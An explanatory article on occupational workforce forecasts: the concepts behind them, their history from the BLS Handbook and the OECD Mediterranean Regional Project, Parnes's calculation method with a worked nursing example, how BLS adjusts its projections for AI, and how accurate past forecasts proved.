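# Workforce forecasts: their record, and what it means for AI that guides training and career choices

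## What workforce forecasts are and who uses them

A workforce forecast is an estimate of how many workers of a particular kind, such as nurses, welders or software developers, a country will have or need at a future date. Governments have commissioned them since the 1940s, and most rich countries now publish them. School-leavers and careers counsellors use them to compare courses, and officials use them to decide which training to pay for and, in some professions, how many students to admit.

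The most common workforce forecast is an occupational demand forecast, an estimate of how many workers employers will want in an occupation at a future date. Some forecasters also estimate how many qualified people there will be, and use the difference to predict a shortage or surplus.

### Demand, supply and shortage

Demand for an occupation is the number of workers employers want to hire at a given wage, and supply is the number of people willing to do the work at that wage. A higher wage increases supply and reduces demand. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting situation in which employers in a particular place want more workers than will take the job under the current pay and conditions. In a surplus, more people want the work than employers will hire.

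Suppose that hospitals in a region want 1,000 nurses at the current salary but only 900 will work for it. The shortage is 100. If the hospitals raise pay, some nurses return from other jobs and some hospitals reorganise their wards to need fewer, until perhaps 950 nurses are both wanted and willing to work. The shortage ends without the region reaching 1,000 nurses. In health care this adjustment can be slow, because a government or an insurer often sets the pay. Even if hospitals can hire all the nurses they want at a low wage, there may still be fewer than the public would like. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron named this a "social demand shortage" in 1959. Public argument about shortages of nurses or teachers often confuses it with a shortage of people willing to work at current pay.

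Even a current shortage is hard to establish. A healthy market always has some vacancies, and no agreed line separates a tight market from a short one. When Barnow and colleagues wrote, the United States had no vacancy figures for most occupations, and its official classification put all computer programmers in one category, whatever languages they knew. So they looked for the steps employers take when they cannot recruit, which include advertising more widely, using more overtime, lowering entry requirements and raising pay. They found no shortage of home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists or special education teachers, although shortages had been reported in all four occupations. This was probably in large part because the country was in a deep recession. Employers recalled an earlier shortage of pharmacists, which began when grocery stores opened pharmacy counters and pharmacies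 extended their hours. Wages then rose, and demand for pharmacists fell.

An occupation's growth is also a poor guide to how many newcomers it will take on. In many occupations, most openings come from replacement demand, the need to fill the posts of people who retire or leave for other work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency behind the best-known American projections, gives a made-up example in its factsheet *Employment Projections concepts*. One occupation grows from 13,000 jobs to 20,000 in ten years, a rise of 54 percent, and has about 2,000 openings a year. Another loses 5,000 jobs over the same decade but still has 20,000 openings a year, because so many of its workers leave.

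### Forecasts, requirements and projections

People use the word "forecast" for three kinds of number. A forecast in the strict sense is a claim about what will happen. A requirement is the number of workers a country would need to reach a target, such as the number of engineers needed to double industrial output in fifteen years. A projection is the number that would result if stated assumptions held.

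The difference between a requirement and a forecast goes back to Herbert Parnes, an American economist who set out the planning method of the 1960s. Willems (1996) records in *Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand* that Parnes held that estimating requirements was not the same as forecasting market demand, and called the concept "more a technological than an economic one". This makes a requirement hard to test. If a country misses its growth target and ends up with far fewer engineers than the plan specified, the planner can fairly answer that the target was never reached.

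BLS calls its figures projections rather than forecasts. The 2020 methods handbook for its *Employment Projections* programme explains that a forecast user wants the predicted value itself, while a projection supplies a plausible scenario for thinking about long-term trends. The scenario leaves out recessions and assumes full employment in the target year, with technology advancing about as fast as it has in the past. The technical note to *Employment Projections* for 2025–35, published in August 2026, concedes that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology moves much faster than that. BLS still assumes the historical pace because it has no data on how the productivity effects of artificial intelligence will differ between industries.

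These distinctions make little difference to someone choosing a degree. The same technical note lists students, parents and career counsellors among the people who use the projections to find out which jobs are in demand, and that is a question about what will happen. Anyone who enrols because of a projection is using it as a forecast, however careful its assumptions are.

### Why anyone wants them

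A home care worker can learn the job in weeks, but a specialist doctor needs more than ten years from the first day of medical school, so the labour market may have changed by the time a student qualifies. Barnow and colleagues give physicians as an example of a workforce that cannot grow quickly, even when everybody can see that demand has risen.

Forecasts that guide career choices need a long horizon, because a young person needs to know about the years until training ends and the working lifetime that follows. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Goldstein recalls in *The early history of the Occupational Outlook Handbook* that the committee that proposed the American service compared the task to the Department of Agriculture's crop reports, which looked ahead only one growing season. Forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, a difficulty Willems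 calls the paradox of manpower planning. He concludes that medium-term forecasts seem the most suitable, although a few years' notice is little help in occupations that take the longest to enter.

Some economists think workforce forecasting is unnecessary, since wages rise where workers are scarce and draw people in. Wilson (2001), in *Forecasting skill requirements at national and company levels*, reports the forecasters' reply that shortages persist in many countries and that long training can turn a temporary imbalance into a lasting one. Wilson, who made such forecasts for a living at the University of Warwick, adds that forecasting is inevitable, because students and employers without published figures will act on private guesses with hidden assumptions. This argument shows that somebody's expectations will guide the choice, but not that an official forecast is better than the guess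 it replaces.

### From the shoelace manual to career websites

In Britain, the civil authorities began using formal methods to estimate occupational needs during the Second World War, when they had to divide labour between civilian and military work. The American service began with concern about schools. An advisory committee appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt reported in 1938 that nobody could tell young people with any assurance which occupations offered the best opportunities, and recommended that BLS take on this work. BLS received $40,000 to start in the 1940 fiscal year, but the war then diverted the service's small staff.

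The G.I. Bill of 1944, which paid for the education of returning veterans, revived the project. After the First World War, critics had complained that a similar scheme trained veterans without regard to whether there were jobs for them, so the Veterans Administration asked BLS for information on each occupation. It tied the resulting reports together into a manual, which Goldstein, a former BLS official, describes as the model for the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. BLS first published the *Handbook* in 1949. The first edition sold 40,000 copies, while earlier BLS bulletins on single occupations had sold a few thousand at most.

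Workforce forecasting became more ambitious in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists began to treat education as an investment that raises a country's output, and governments feared running short of scientists, teachers and health workers while farming and construction shed poorly educated workers. According to *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994), planners believed that forecasts could match the output of schools and universities to employers' needs more smoothly than markets would. They used the manpower requirements approach, which starts from a target or forecast for a country's output and derives the workers, and then the graduates, the country needs. The approach spread through several national plans and through the Mediterranean Regional Project, an early-1960s scheme of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. France's economic plan for 1962–65 included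 projections for seven occupational groups in 29 sectors, to check whether the country would have enough qualified workers to reach the plan's goals.

Confidence in workforce forecasts disappeared over the next decade. Hughes (1993) reports in *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries* that French projections for the early 1970s performed poorly and that French planners greatly underestimated the upheaval after the 1973 oil shock. France's plan for 1976–80 no longer gave schools the task of balancing the supply of skills with demand, and the next plan contained no occupational projections. In West Germany, critics also objected that a strict plan for graduates was hard to reconcile with Article 12 of the Basic Law, which guarantees Germans a free choice of occupation and place of education.

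Forecasting continued in North America with less controversy. Hughes suggests this was because American and Canadian departments could publish detailed projections without anyone expecting the government to act on them, whereas in Western Europe an official forecast had political consequences. European governments increasingly passed the work to independent institutes, and forecasters began presenting their forecasts as information. By the 1980s, in Willems's account, the declared purpose in several countries was "market transparency". The reasoning was that students choose badly because they cannot see the consequences, so forecasters should show them the trends and let them choose. In 1987 the Dutch education ministry commissioned a research centre at Maastricht University to make forecasts that mainly serve career guidance. In the United States, the career handbook came to include numerical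 projections. According to the history page of BLS's *Employment Projections* programme, the first formal ones appeared in the 1960s, and BLS has issued a new ten-year set every year since 2019.

Wilson noted in 2001 that some East Asian economies still used planning, and it is still used in Europe for health workers. The European Union's *Handbook on planning methodologies* (2015) covers the systems of Belgium, the Netherlands, England, Norway and Spain, and has a chapter on how planning connects to policy.

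### Three uses of a forecast

One use is to inform the public. An agency publishes the outlook for each occupation for anyone to read, as with the American handbook. This purpose affects how many occupations a forecast covers. In the early 1990s the Canadian and American projections, written largely for career guidance, covered about 500 occupations each, while most European forecasts, written for policy makers, covered 50 groups or fewer. *Informing youngsters and employers about labour market prospects*, an article on the Dutch forecasts, points out that employers can use the same information to change their recruitment or the terms they offer before a shortage arrives.

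Forecasts are also used to advise individuals. A counsellor, a job centre or, lately, an AI system turns the general outlook into a suggestion for one person with particular grades and tastes. The early American counsellors were badly placed to do this. Goldstein found that many were the only staff member in the school apart from the nurse, had little time to study occupations, and by 1946 were more excited by a new style of counselling in which the counsellor gave no advice.

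Policy makers also use forecasts to set the number of training places or their funding. A health ministry that expects too few doctors can raise the intake of its medical schools. In the United States, forecasts affect training less directly. States base their own projections on the national ones, and policy makers draw on both when deciding which programmes to fund.

Hughes counts only two roles for workforce forecasts, policy and information. Personal advice should be counted separately because it can be far more persuasive than a table in a library, though students can still ignore it. Applicants turned away because places are limited have no such freedom. All of these uses can become steering, which means influencing training and career choices through advice, ranking, funding or limits on places, but some influence those choices more strongly than others.

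### Checking a forecast against what happened

Employment in the target year is an imperfect test of an old demand forecast, because employment depends on supply as well as demand. In the hospital example, a forecast of demand for 1,000 nurses at the current salary would have been exactly right, but the employment statistics would have shown 900. Employment can also rise because supply did, as when a country trains more teachers and then finds posts for them.

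Subtracting the official projection of the labour force from the projection of jobs does not reveal a future shortage. BLS had projected a labour force of 162.3 million people and 165.3 million jobs for 2012, and readers of such figures concluded that the country would be 3 million workers short. Horrigan (2004), a BLS official, addressed this common mistake in *Employment projections to 2012*. One total counts people and the other counts jobs, some people hold two jobs, and the totals come from different surveys. More basically, the BLS model assumes that the labour market clears, so a larger labour force produces more employment. BLS still says that it does not project shortages or surpluses on its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* page, updated in November 2026.

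People can also change whether a forecast comes true by reacting to it. Suppose a ministry warns of a shortage of 1,000 physiotherapists in eight years' time, and 1,000 additional students read the warning and qualify. The shortage never happens, so the forecast looks badly wrong, though it may have been very useful. If 3,000 students respond, the country gets a surplus instead. A forecast that becomes less true because people act on it is self-defeating. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Predictions that a trade is dying, for example, may keep apprentices away until workshops close for lack of staff.

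A forecast may alter behaviour. Wilson calls this one of the key problems of all social science forecasting, but adds that altering behaviour is often the aim. The Canadian government allowed for this effect in its projections. Hughes explains that they showed the imbalances that would arise if nobody took steps through training or immigration to prevent them. If the steps worked, the imbalances would not occur.

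A missed forecast can therefore mean that the forecaster was wrong about the economy, that the forecast changed the outcome, or both. So judging the past eighty years of forecasts means asking how accurate they were and how much they changed what they predicted.

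## How an occupational demand forecast is calculated

Most national forecasts of occupational demand use the same calculation. The forecaster estimates how much each industry will produce, works out how many workers that output needs, and divides those workers among occupations. Hughes describes the result as a table with a row for each occupation and a column for each industry. The hospital column gives the total number of hospital workers, and the nurse row gives the total number of nurses across all industries.

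Herbert Parnes set out the full calculation, the manpower requirements approach, in 1962. It has eight steps:

1. Count the workers in the starting year by industry, occupation and education.
2. Forecast the total labour force in the target year.
3. Forecast employment in each industry.
4. Divide each industry's employment among occupations, and add up each occupation across industries.
5. Convert the occupational totals into numbers of people with each type of education.
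6. Estimate how many people with each type of education the country will have anyway.
7. Compare the two figures to find how far the yearly number of graduates must change.
8. Work out how many students must enrol to produce those graduates.

A forecaster who only wants to know the demand for each occupation can stop after the fourth step.

### From output to occupations

Parnes seldom wrote his method as mathematics, so Willems supplied the formulas. They appear here in slightly simpler notation, and every quantity refers to the target year. The labour force is

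L = Σₓ rₓ × Pₓ

where P is the number of people in group x, such as women aged 25 to 29, and r is their participation rate, the proportion who work or look for work. The sign Σ means "add up over all the groups". If a country will have a million women in that group and 80 percent of them participate, they contribute 800,000 workers. Planners estimate participation from past trends and from changes they expect, such as earlier retirement. The total is a ceiling on what any plan can require.

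For employment in each industry, the best known of Parnes's methods is

Lᵢ = Yᵢ ÷ bᵢ

where Y is the output of industry i and b is its output per worker. In a plan Y is a target, and in a forecast it is a prediction. If hospitals will supply care worth 36 billion euros and each worker produces 60,000 euros' worth, they need 600,000 workers. If each worker produces 10 percent more, they need about 545,000.

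The number of workers in an occupation is then

Lⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ × Lᵢ

where a is the occupational share, the fraction of workers in industry i who are in occupation j. Parnes offered planners several ways to estimate future shares. They could extend past trends, or copy the shares of richer countries or of the most modern firms, on the theory that their own industries would come to resemble them. For occupations such as medicine and teaching, they could apply set ratios.

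### A worked example

Suppose hospitals employ 500,000 people, 30 percent of them nurses, and clinics employ 200,000, 10 percent of them nurses. A forecaster expects both to grow over the next ten years. She also expects hospitals to give some nursing work to assistants, and clinics to treat more patients who need a nurse.

| | Workers now | Nurse share now | Nurses now | Workers in ten years | Nurse share in ten years | Nurses in ten years |
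|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 500,000 | 30% | 150,000 | 600,000 | 28% | 168,000 |
| Clinics | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 260,000 | 12% | 31,200 |
| Total | 700,000 | | 170,000 | 860,000 | | 199,200 |

Demand for nurses rises by 29,200. The full table also shows why, and Hughes gives this as the reason for building it. If the shares had not changed, the growth of hospitals and clinics would have added 36,000 nurses. The lower hospital share removes 12,000 of them, and the higher clinic share adds 5,200.

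If the forecaster had put the future hospital share at 26 percent, the country would need 187,200 nurses, only 17,200 more than now. Lowering that one share by two percentage points reduces the forecast number of nurses by 6 percent, but it reduces the forecast growth by about two fifths. BLS advises readers of its projections to look at the direction and relative size of the changes rather than the precise values. Both versions of this example show growth, but its relative size is less certain, because nursing grows by 17 percent in one and 10 percent in the other.

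Replacement demand makes the forecast less sensitive to the shares. Suppose that 3 percent of nurses retire or leave the occupation each year. If employment rises steadily, it averages 184,600 over the decade, so about 55,400 nurses leave. Adding the 29,200 new posts gives about 84,600 openings. The lower hospital share gives about 70,800 openings, only a sixth fewer.

However, the number of openings depends heavily on the leaving rate. Parnes suggested that planners without better data use 2½ percent a year, which would reduce the openings in the example by about 9,200. He warned that the true rate would be lower in a growing profession and higher in one with many women.

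Forecasters often estimate the leaving rate by following age groups. If an occupation has 40,000 workers aged 55 to 59, and five years later has 24,000 aged 60 to 64, at least 16,000 have left. Some early models were cruder. One Canadian model applied the same retirement rates to almost 500 occupations, which Willems calls very unrealistic. BLS stopped projecting replacement demand in the early 1980s because it was worried about its data, and resumed in the 1990s with a method based on age groups.

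BLS now uses survey data to estimate how likely each kind of worker is to leave the labour force or move to another occupation. This method also counts people the age-group method misses, such as a 35-year-old nurse who moves into insurance while another 35-year-old returns to nursing. The two methods' estimates of openings are therefore not comparable.

### From occupations to graduates

An education ministry needs to know how many graduates to produce. The conversion has the same form as the one from industries to occupations:

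Lₖ = Σⱼ eⱼₖ × Lⱼ

where e is the fraction of workers in occupation j who have education of type k. This is simple for nurses, nearly all of whom hold a nursing qualification, but harder for managers, who come from many courses. If a plan calls for 50,000 managers and 40 percent of today's managers have degrees, the formula gives 20,000 graduates. Parnes admitted that this treats the present mix of qualifications as the best one, which it generally is not.

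The planner then estimates the supply of people with each qualification:

S′ = S × (1 − λ) + N × (1 − λ′)

Here S is the number in the labour force now, S′ is the number at the end of the period, and N is the number of newcomers. The leaving rates are λ for existing workers and λ′ for newcomers, who leave less often because they are younger. In principle a planner could do this calculation for each occupation, but that requires knowing how many graduates will take jobs unrelated to their courses. Parnes thought the data were too poor for this and recommended estimating supply by qualification only.

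In the nurse example, the 84,600 openings come to about 8,460 a year. If nursing schools produce 7,000 graduates a year and all of them become nurses, the country needs another 1,460 a year. If a fifth of students drop out, the schools must admit about 10,600 a year to fill all the openings.

### The Mediterranean Regional Project

The OECD tried the whole method in the Mediterranean Regional Project, with Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia taking part. The idea came from an OECD conference on economic growth and investment in education, held in Washington in late 1961, where speakers argued that countries needed long-term educational planning to reach their growth targets (*Background and Objectives of the Mediterranean Regional Project*). Kelly (1963), in *Mediterranean Project of OECD*, called the project "an international experiment in educational planning".

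Each country was to estimate the education its workers would need over the next fifteen years. According to Willems, Parnes expected planners to then work out how many teachers and schools and how much equipment the country needed, review its existing courses, and estimate the cost of expansion. They would finish with a timetable and annual budgets for the government to adopt.

The need for teachers complicates the calculation, because a country that wants more graduates must first use some of its graduates to teach. The Dutch economists Tinbergen and Bos included this in a planning model published in 1965. In their model, people with higher education work either in production or as teachers in secondary and higher education. With 25 students per teacher, 100,000 additional students require 4,000 graduates to teach instead of working in production. In the simplest version of the model, only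 10 percent of educated workers leave the labour force every six years, which Willems thinks is rather low. At the rate of 3 percent a year used in the nurse example, about 17 percent would leave over six years.

Hollister evaluated the project for the OECD in 1967 and found that its weak point was how it converted occupations into education requirements. A country may need more educated workers because its labour force grows, because occupations that require education expand, or because people in the same occupations have more education than before. The method was designed mainly to capture the expansion of occupations that require education, but Hollister found that rising education within occupations seemed to matter most.

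This finding has two possible explanations. Clerks' work may have become harder, so that employers needed better educated clerks. Or schools may have produced more graduates, whom employers then hired as clerks. In that case the supposed requirement reflected the supply of graduates, and a ministry would learn little from it about what employers needed. Hollister could not settle which explanation was right, and concluded that the evidence raised "basic doubts" about the approach as planners then practised it.

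### How BLS makes its projections

BLS uses the occupational part of this method but does not convert the results into numbers of graduates. It reports the education that entrants to each occupation typically need, but not how many people should study what. Its 1963 projections to 1975 covered 162 occupations in 124 industries, and its latest cover about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. According to BLS, the basic method has changed little since the late 1970s.

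BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes six steps, which project the labour force, the whole economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment. BLS may repeat the sequence several times until the results are consistent.

BLS projects the labour force by multiplying the Census Bureau's population projections by participation rates extended from past trends. It enters the result into a commercial model of the whole economy and sets the model to reach full employment in the target year. At full employment, the only people out of work are those between jobs, and the economy produces as much as its resources allow. BLS assumes full employment because people use the projections to plan careers and training, and lasting changes in the economy matter more to those plans than recessions do. The assumption also gives every edition the same reference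 point, near the peak of a business cycle.

Under full employment, the size of the labour force largely determines the total number of jobs, so the later steps mostly divide that total. If BLS expects more jobs in health care, it must expect fewer somewhere else.

BLS next estimates what households, businesses, governments and foreign buyers will purchase. It splits each purchase between the industries that earn money from it. If a shop buys a sweater for 10 dollars and sells it for 20, BLS assigns 10 dollars to textiles and 10 to retail.

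Producing anything also requires goods from other industries. A car needs steel, and steel needs electricity. BLS accounts for these with an input-output model, a set of tables that record what each industry buys from the others:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e is the list of final purchases by product, and g is the output that each industry must produce. B records how much of each product an industry uses per dollar of its own output, D records which industries make each product, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse, marked ⁻¹, adds up every round of purchases: the car, the steel in the car, the electricity used to make the steel, and so on.

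To turn output into jobs, BLS estimates from past data how the hours worked in each industry depend on its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands for technology. BLS then divides the resulting hours by the average working week to get the number of jobs. Analysts compare the implied productivity with past levels and change it where they expect a new technology to make it depart from the trend.

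The occupational shares come from a survey of employers. In the early 1990s, BLS first assumed that shares would stay constant, then adjusted some of them. Its economists now read articles and outside projections and interview experts to decide whether each occupation's shares should change. They look for changes in what an industry produces, which firms employ the people who do a task, how much each worker can produce, which occupation does the task, and whether a machine does it instead.

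The occupational shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so an analyst cannot change one alone. If nurses fall from 30 to 28 percent of hospital employment, all other hospital occupations together must rise from 70 to 72 percent. BLS scales those shares to fit and then checks for unintended increases.

BLS also publishes a reason for each adjustment. In the table for its 2024–34 projections, BLS lowered the share of computer programmers because software was automating some of their work and other computer occupations were taking over the rest. It raised the share of software developers because it expected more products to contain software. Readers can therefore see the judgement behind a projection and disagree with it.

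### How BLS allows for AI

BLS treats AI like any other new technology and changes a share only when it has convincing evidence. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, give two earlier examples. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were about to replace film, and BLS projected a 23.6 percent fall in the number of photographic process workers between 2004 and 2014, although employment had not yet begun to drop. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving lorries to replace drivers. BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay them, so it did not change its projection. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

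Machovec and colleagues present both decisions as successes, but the photography case also shows a drawback of caution. Employment of photographic process workers fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800 by 2014. BLS predicted a decline but underestimated it by more than half, even though the technology's effects were unusually easy to foresee.

To decide which occupations to examine for AI, BLS used exposure scores, which researchers calculate by comparing what AI can do with the tasks in each job. Its analysts then asked whether AI would reduce the number of workers needed, and whether something else would offset the reduction. The case studies by Machovec and colleagues used information available in June 2024 and covered the 2023–33 projections:

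| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | AI speeds up coding, but cheaper software and new AI systems raise demand |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | The population is ageing, and older clients prefer human advice |
| Civil engineers | +6.5% | Regulations require an engineer to approve the work |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Lawyers must check what AI produces |
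| All occupations | +4.0% | |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review and research |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | AI produces credit reports faster |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI estimates damage from photographs |

Each projection depends on how an analyst weighs higher productivity against higher demand. For software developers, Machovec and colleagues accepted that productivity could grow faster than demand but found no clear evidence that it would, so BLS projected fast employment growth. A student might reasonably see the same uncertainty as a reason for caution.

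BLS has since lowered some of these figures. In its article on the 2024–34 projections, it expected employment to grow 0.2 percent for paralegals and fall 5.1 percent for claims adjusters.

The newest projections, published in August 2026, run from 2025 to 2035. BLS expects total employment to grow by 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs. It expects AI to increase demand for data scientists (up 34.6 percent) and for workers in electricity generation and data processing. BLS projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, the largest loss of any major group, partly because of AI. Despite another year of AI development, that is close to the 3.9 percent loss it projected a year earlier. TechInformed, a trade publication, noted that BLS attributes some of the steepest declines to older technology, such as the automated phone systems replacing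 telephone operators.

This stability comes largely from the method. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, its staff considered AI agents as well as language models and image generators, but generally made conservative adjustments. Even if BLS dropped its assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace, its assumption of full employment would limit what the projections could show. BLS explains that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its method would give higher output and the same number of jobs. Because the method allows AI to move jobs between occupations but not to cause mass unemployment, the projected growth in total employment is no evidence that AI will leave the number of jobs intact.

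Alongside the new projections, BLS began publishing a separate rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three studies of what AI could do with two records of how people use it, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks the occupations on each measure, takes the median rank within each kind of evidence, and sorts them into four groups from low to very high.

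BLS offers the ratings as an aid to career planning, but warns that they do not forecast employment or wages. They only compare occupations with one another, and do not distinguish jobs that AI might replace from jobs that it might make more productive. The three studies of what AI could do reflect its abilities in mid-2023 or earlier. BLS also warns that a low rating does not mean an occupation is safe from future technology.

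## How accurate the forecasts have been

Evaluators check an old forecast by comparing it with the employment figures for its target year. They do this in four main ways, and the same forecast can look good by one measure and poor by another.

### How evaluators measure accuracy

The most common measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The evaluator finds the percentage by which the forecast missed in each occupation, ignores whether it was too high or too low, and takes the average:

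MAPE = (1/n) × Σⱼ |Eⱼ|

Here n is the number of occupations and Eⱼ is the percentage error for occupation j. If a forecast covers two occupations and misses the number of welders by 10 percent and the number of bakers by 30 percent, its MAPE is 20 percent. Hughes reports that forecasters often count a MAPE below 10 percent as accurate. Some also check whether at least half of the individual forecasts fall within 10 percent of the outcome.

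A plain average of forecast errors counts every occupation equally, so some evaluators weight each error by the occupation's size. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) reports both averages for the projections BLS published in 1989. Across 338 occupations, the mean absolute percentage error was 45.2 percent unweighted and 15.0 percent weighted, because the largest percentage misses were in small occupations. The weighted figure is a better guide for someone entering a common job, and the unweighted figure for someone considering an unusual one.

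MAPE also measures the error in the total number of workers, most of whom were already in the occupation when the forecaster began. BLS projected that the number of cashiers would grow by about 304,000 between 1988 and 2000, to 2,614,000. It grew by 979,000, to 3,289,000. The projected total was 21 percent too low, but the projected growth was less than a third of the actual growth. If an occupation grows from 100,000 to 110,000 workers, a forecast of no change is off by only 9 percent and meets the usual standard.

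A simpler test is whether an occupation grew or shrank as forecast. This matters to anyone considering a trade that may be dying, but the test treats a slight decline and a collapse alike. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and colleagues, 1997), written by BLS staff, found that the agency had correctly expected industries to use fewer typists but had underestimated the decrease. The test is also easy to pass when the economy is growing, because most occupations grow then.

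Evaluators can also compare employment shares. An occupation's employment share is its fraction of all the jobs in the country, unlike its occupational share, which refers to one industry. The dissimilarity index adds up the differences between the forecast shares f and the actual shares a, and halves the total:

D = ½ × Σⱼ |fⱼ − aⱼ|

Suppose a forecaster expects nurses to hold 3 percent of jobs, clerks 10 percent and everyone else 87 percent, and the actual shares turn out to be 4, 8 and 88 percent. The differences are 1, 2 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 4. D is half of that, or 2, which means the forecaster put 2 percent of all jobs in the wrong occupation. The formula halves the total because each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation where the forecast was too high and once in the one where it was too low. BLS's recent evaluations report the total without halving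 it.

Comparing forecast and actual shares of employment shows whether the forecaster understood how the mix of jobs would change, but does not measure any error in total employment. A forecaster who got every share right but did not foresee a recession would score perfectly, even though the forecast number of workers in every occupation would be too high.

These scores mean little without a comparison. BLS notes that every comparable set of American projections derives in some way from its own, so evaluators use a naive model, a simple rule that a forecast must beat to be worth having. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* sets the standard that its full model should outperform the naive one for most of the variables it publishes. For occupations, the naive model assumes that every employment share stays the same. Another common naive model assumes that past trends continue.

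How well BLS's forecasts compare with a naive model can depend on which model is used. For nine broad occupational groups in 2000, Stekler and Thomas calculated a dissimilarity index of 2.12 for BLS, 3.12 for a model that assumed unchanged shares and 4.53 for one that assumed trends would continue. BLS's error was about a third smaller than the first model's and less than half the second's.

### Forecasts from the 1960s to the early 1990s

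Hughes collected evaluations from four countries in 1994. All the averages are unweighted because most of the forecasts lacked the figures needed for weighting.

| Country | Period | Occupational groups | MAPE | Forecasts within 10% | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | 29% | −43% to +136% |
| | 1960–75 | 9 | 6% | 89% | −7% to +10% |
| | 1970–80 | 64 | 22% | 38% | −47% to +89% |
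| | 1970–80 | 9 | 7% | 67% | −17% to +1% |
| | 1980–90 | 131 | 21% | 26% | −97% to +56% |
| | 1980–90 | 8 | 9% | 63% | −22% to +16% |
| Canada | 1961–71 | 12 | 10% | 58% | −46% to +15% |
| | 1967–75 | 12 | 12% | 42% | −40% to +14% |
| | 1974–81 | 10 | 13% | 70% | −43% to +10% |
| | 1986–92 | 79 | 12% | 35% | −47% to +25% |
| | 1986–92 | 20 | 7% | 71% | −26% to +44% |
| France | 1966–70 | 105 | about 10% | | −63% to +21% |
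| | 1966–70 | 16 | about 6% | 94% | −15% to +9% |
| | 1971–75 | 40 | about 12% | | |
| Netherlands | 1987–92 | 73 | 23% | | −75% to +138% |

In the United States, forecasts for detailed occupations missed by 21 or 22 percent on average in all three periods, while those for broad groups missed by 6 to 9 percent. For 1970–80, half of the detailed forecasts missed by more than 20 percent. Hughes concluded that the forecasts for major groups were satisfactory and that the detailed ones could be improved considerably.

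The table does not allow a ranking of countries, because the forecast horizons differ. The French forecasts for 1966–70 covered only four years, and the American ones ten to fifteen. But a short horizon does not guarantee accuracy, since the Dutch forecasts missed by 23 percent after only five years.

Hughes saw some evidence of progress, because the American error stayed the same while the number of occupations rose. Rosenthal (1999), the official in charge of the BLS projections, reviewed fifty years of them in *The quality of BLS projections*. He found that BLS had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time, despite changing its procedures.

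The older figures may also overstate how accurate the forecasts were. Only 76 of the 162 occupations in BLS's 1960–75 projections were still similar enough to check after the census changed its classification. Officials usually redefine an occupation because the work has changed, so the occupations that dropped out were probably harder to forecast.

### Why detailed forecasts are less accurate

Errors for individual occupations partly cancel within a broad group. Suppose a forecaster expects 100,000 bookkeepers and 100,000 payroll clerks, and employers end up with 120,000 bookkeepers and 80,000 payroll clerks because they reorganised the work. The two forecasts miss by 17 and 25 percent of actual employment, an average of 21 percent, but the forecast for the two occupations together is exactly right.

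Even without such reorganisation, unrelated errors tend to offset one another. If a group contains ten equally large occupations, and their forecasts typically miss by 20 percent with independent errors, the group forecast will typically miss by about 6 percent (20 ÷ √10). This reduction is close to the gap between detailed and broad forecasts in the American figures. Errors that affect a whole group, such as expecting too few hospital jobs of every kind, do not offset one another.

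Small occupations are also harder to forecast. Surveys include few of their workers, so forecasters start from poorer data, and the opening or closing of a few large workplaces can change the total. Hughes found that the number of groups explained about half of the rise in average error across his table.

He thought detailed forecasts could still be useful, since readers may only need to know which way demand is moving. The Dutch centre at Maastricht describes the outlook for an occupation in words, from "poor" to "good". This keeps readers from relying on precise figures that the forecaster cannot justify, but it helps only if occupations rated "good" do better than those rated "poor".

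### BLS's evaluations since 2008

BLS now regularly publishes evaluations of its ten-year projections. The *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 appeared in April 2026. The table compares its results with those of the 2012–22 edition and the BLS evaluation for 2008–18. BLS did not evaluate the 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data.

| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
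|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth, projected | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Correct on growth or decline | | 77% | 86% |
| Correct on which would outgrow the economy | 52% | 67% | |
| Summed share error, BLS | | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Summed share error, unchanged shares | | 17.8 | 21.1 |

BLS was right about growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups in 2014–24. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major groups, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of them grew. The comparison is rough because BLS does not specify which level of grouping its 86 percent refers to. BLS had projected that two major groups would shrink, but four did, so at least two groups that it expected to grow lost jobs. This kind of error does the most harm to people who trained for the work.

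Total growth was almost twice the projected rate, an error of 6.4 percentage points. BLS attributes the difference to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic. Projections can also be too high, as the one for 2008–18 was. The 6.4-point error is a reason for caution about the current projection of 3.5 percent.

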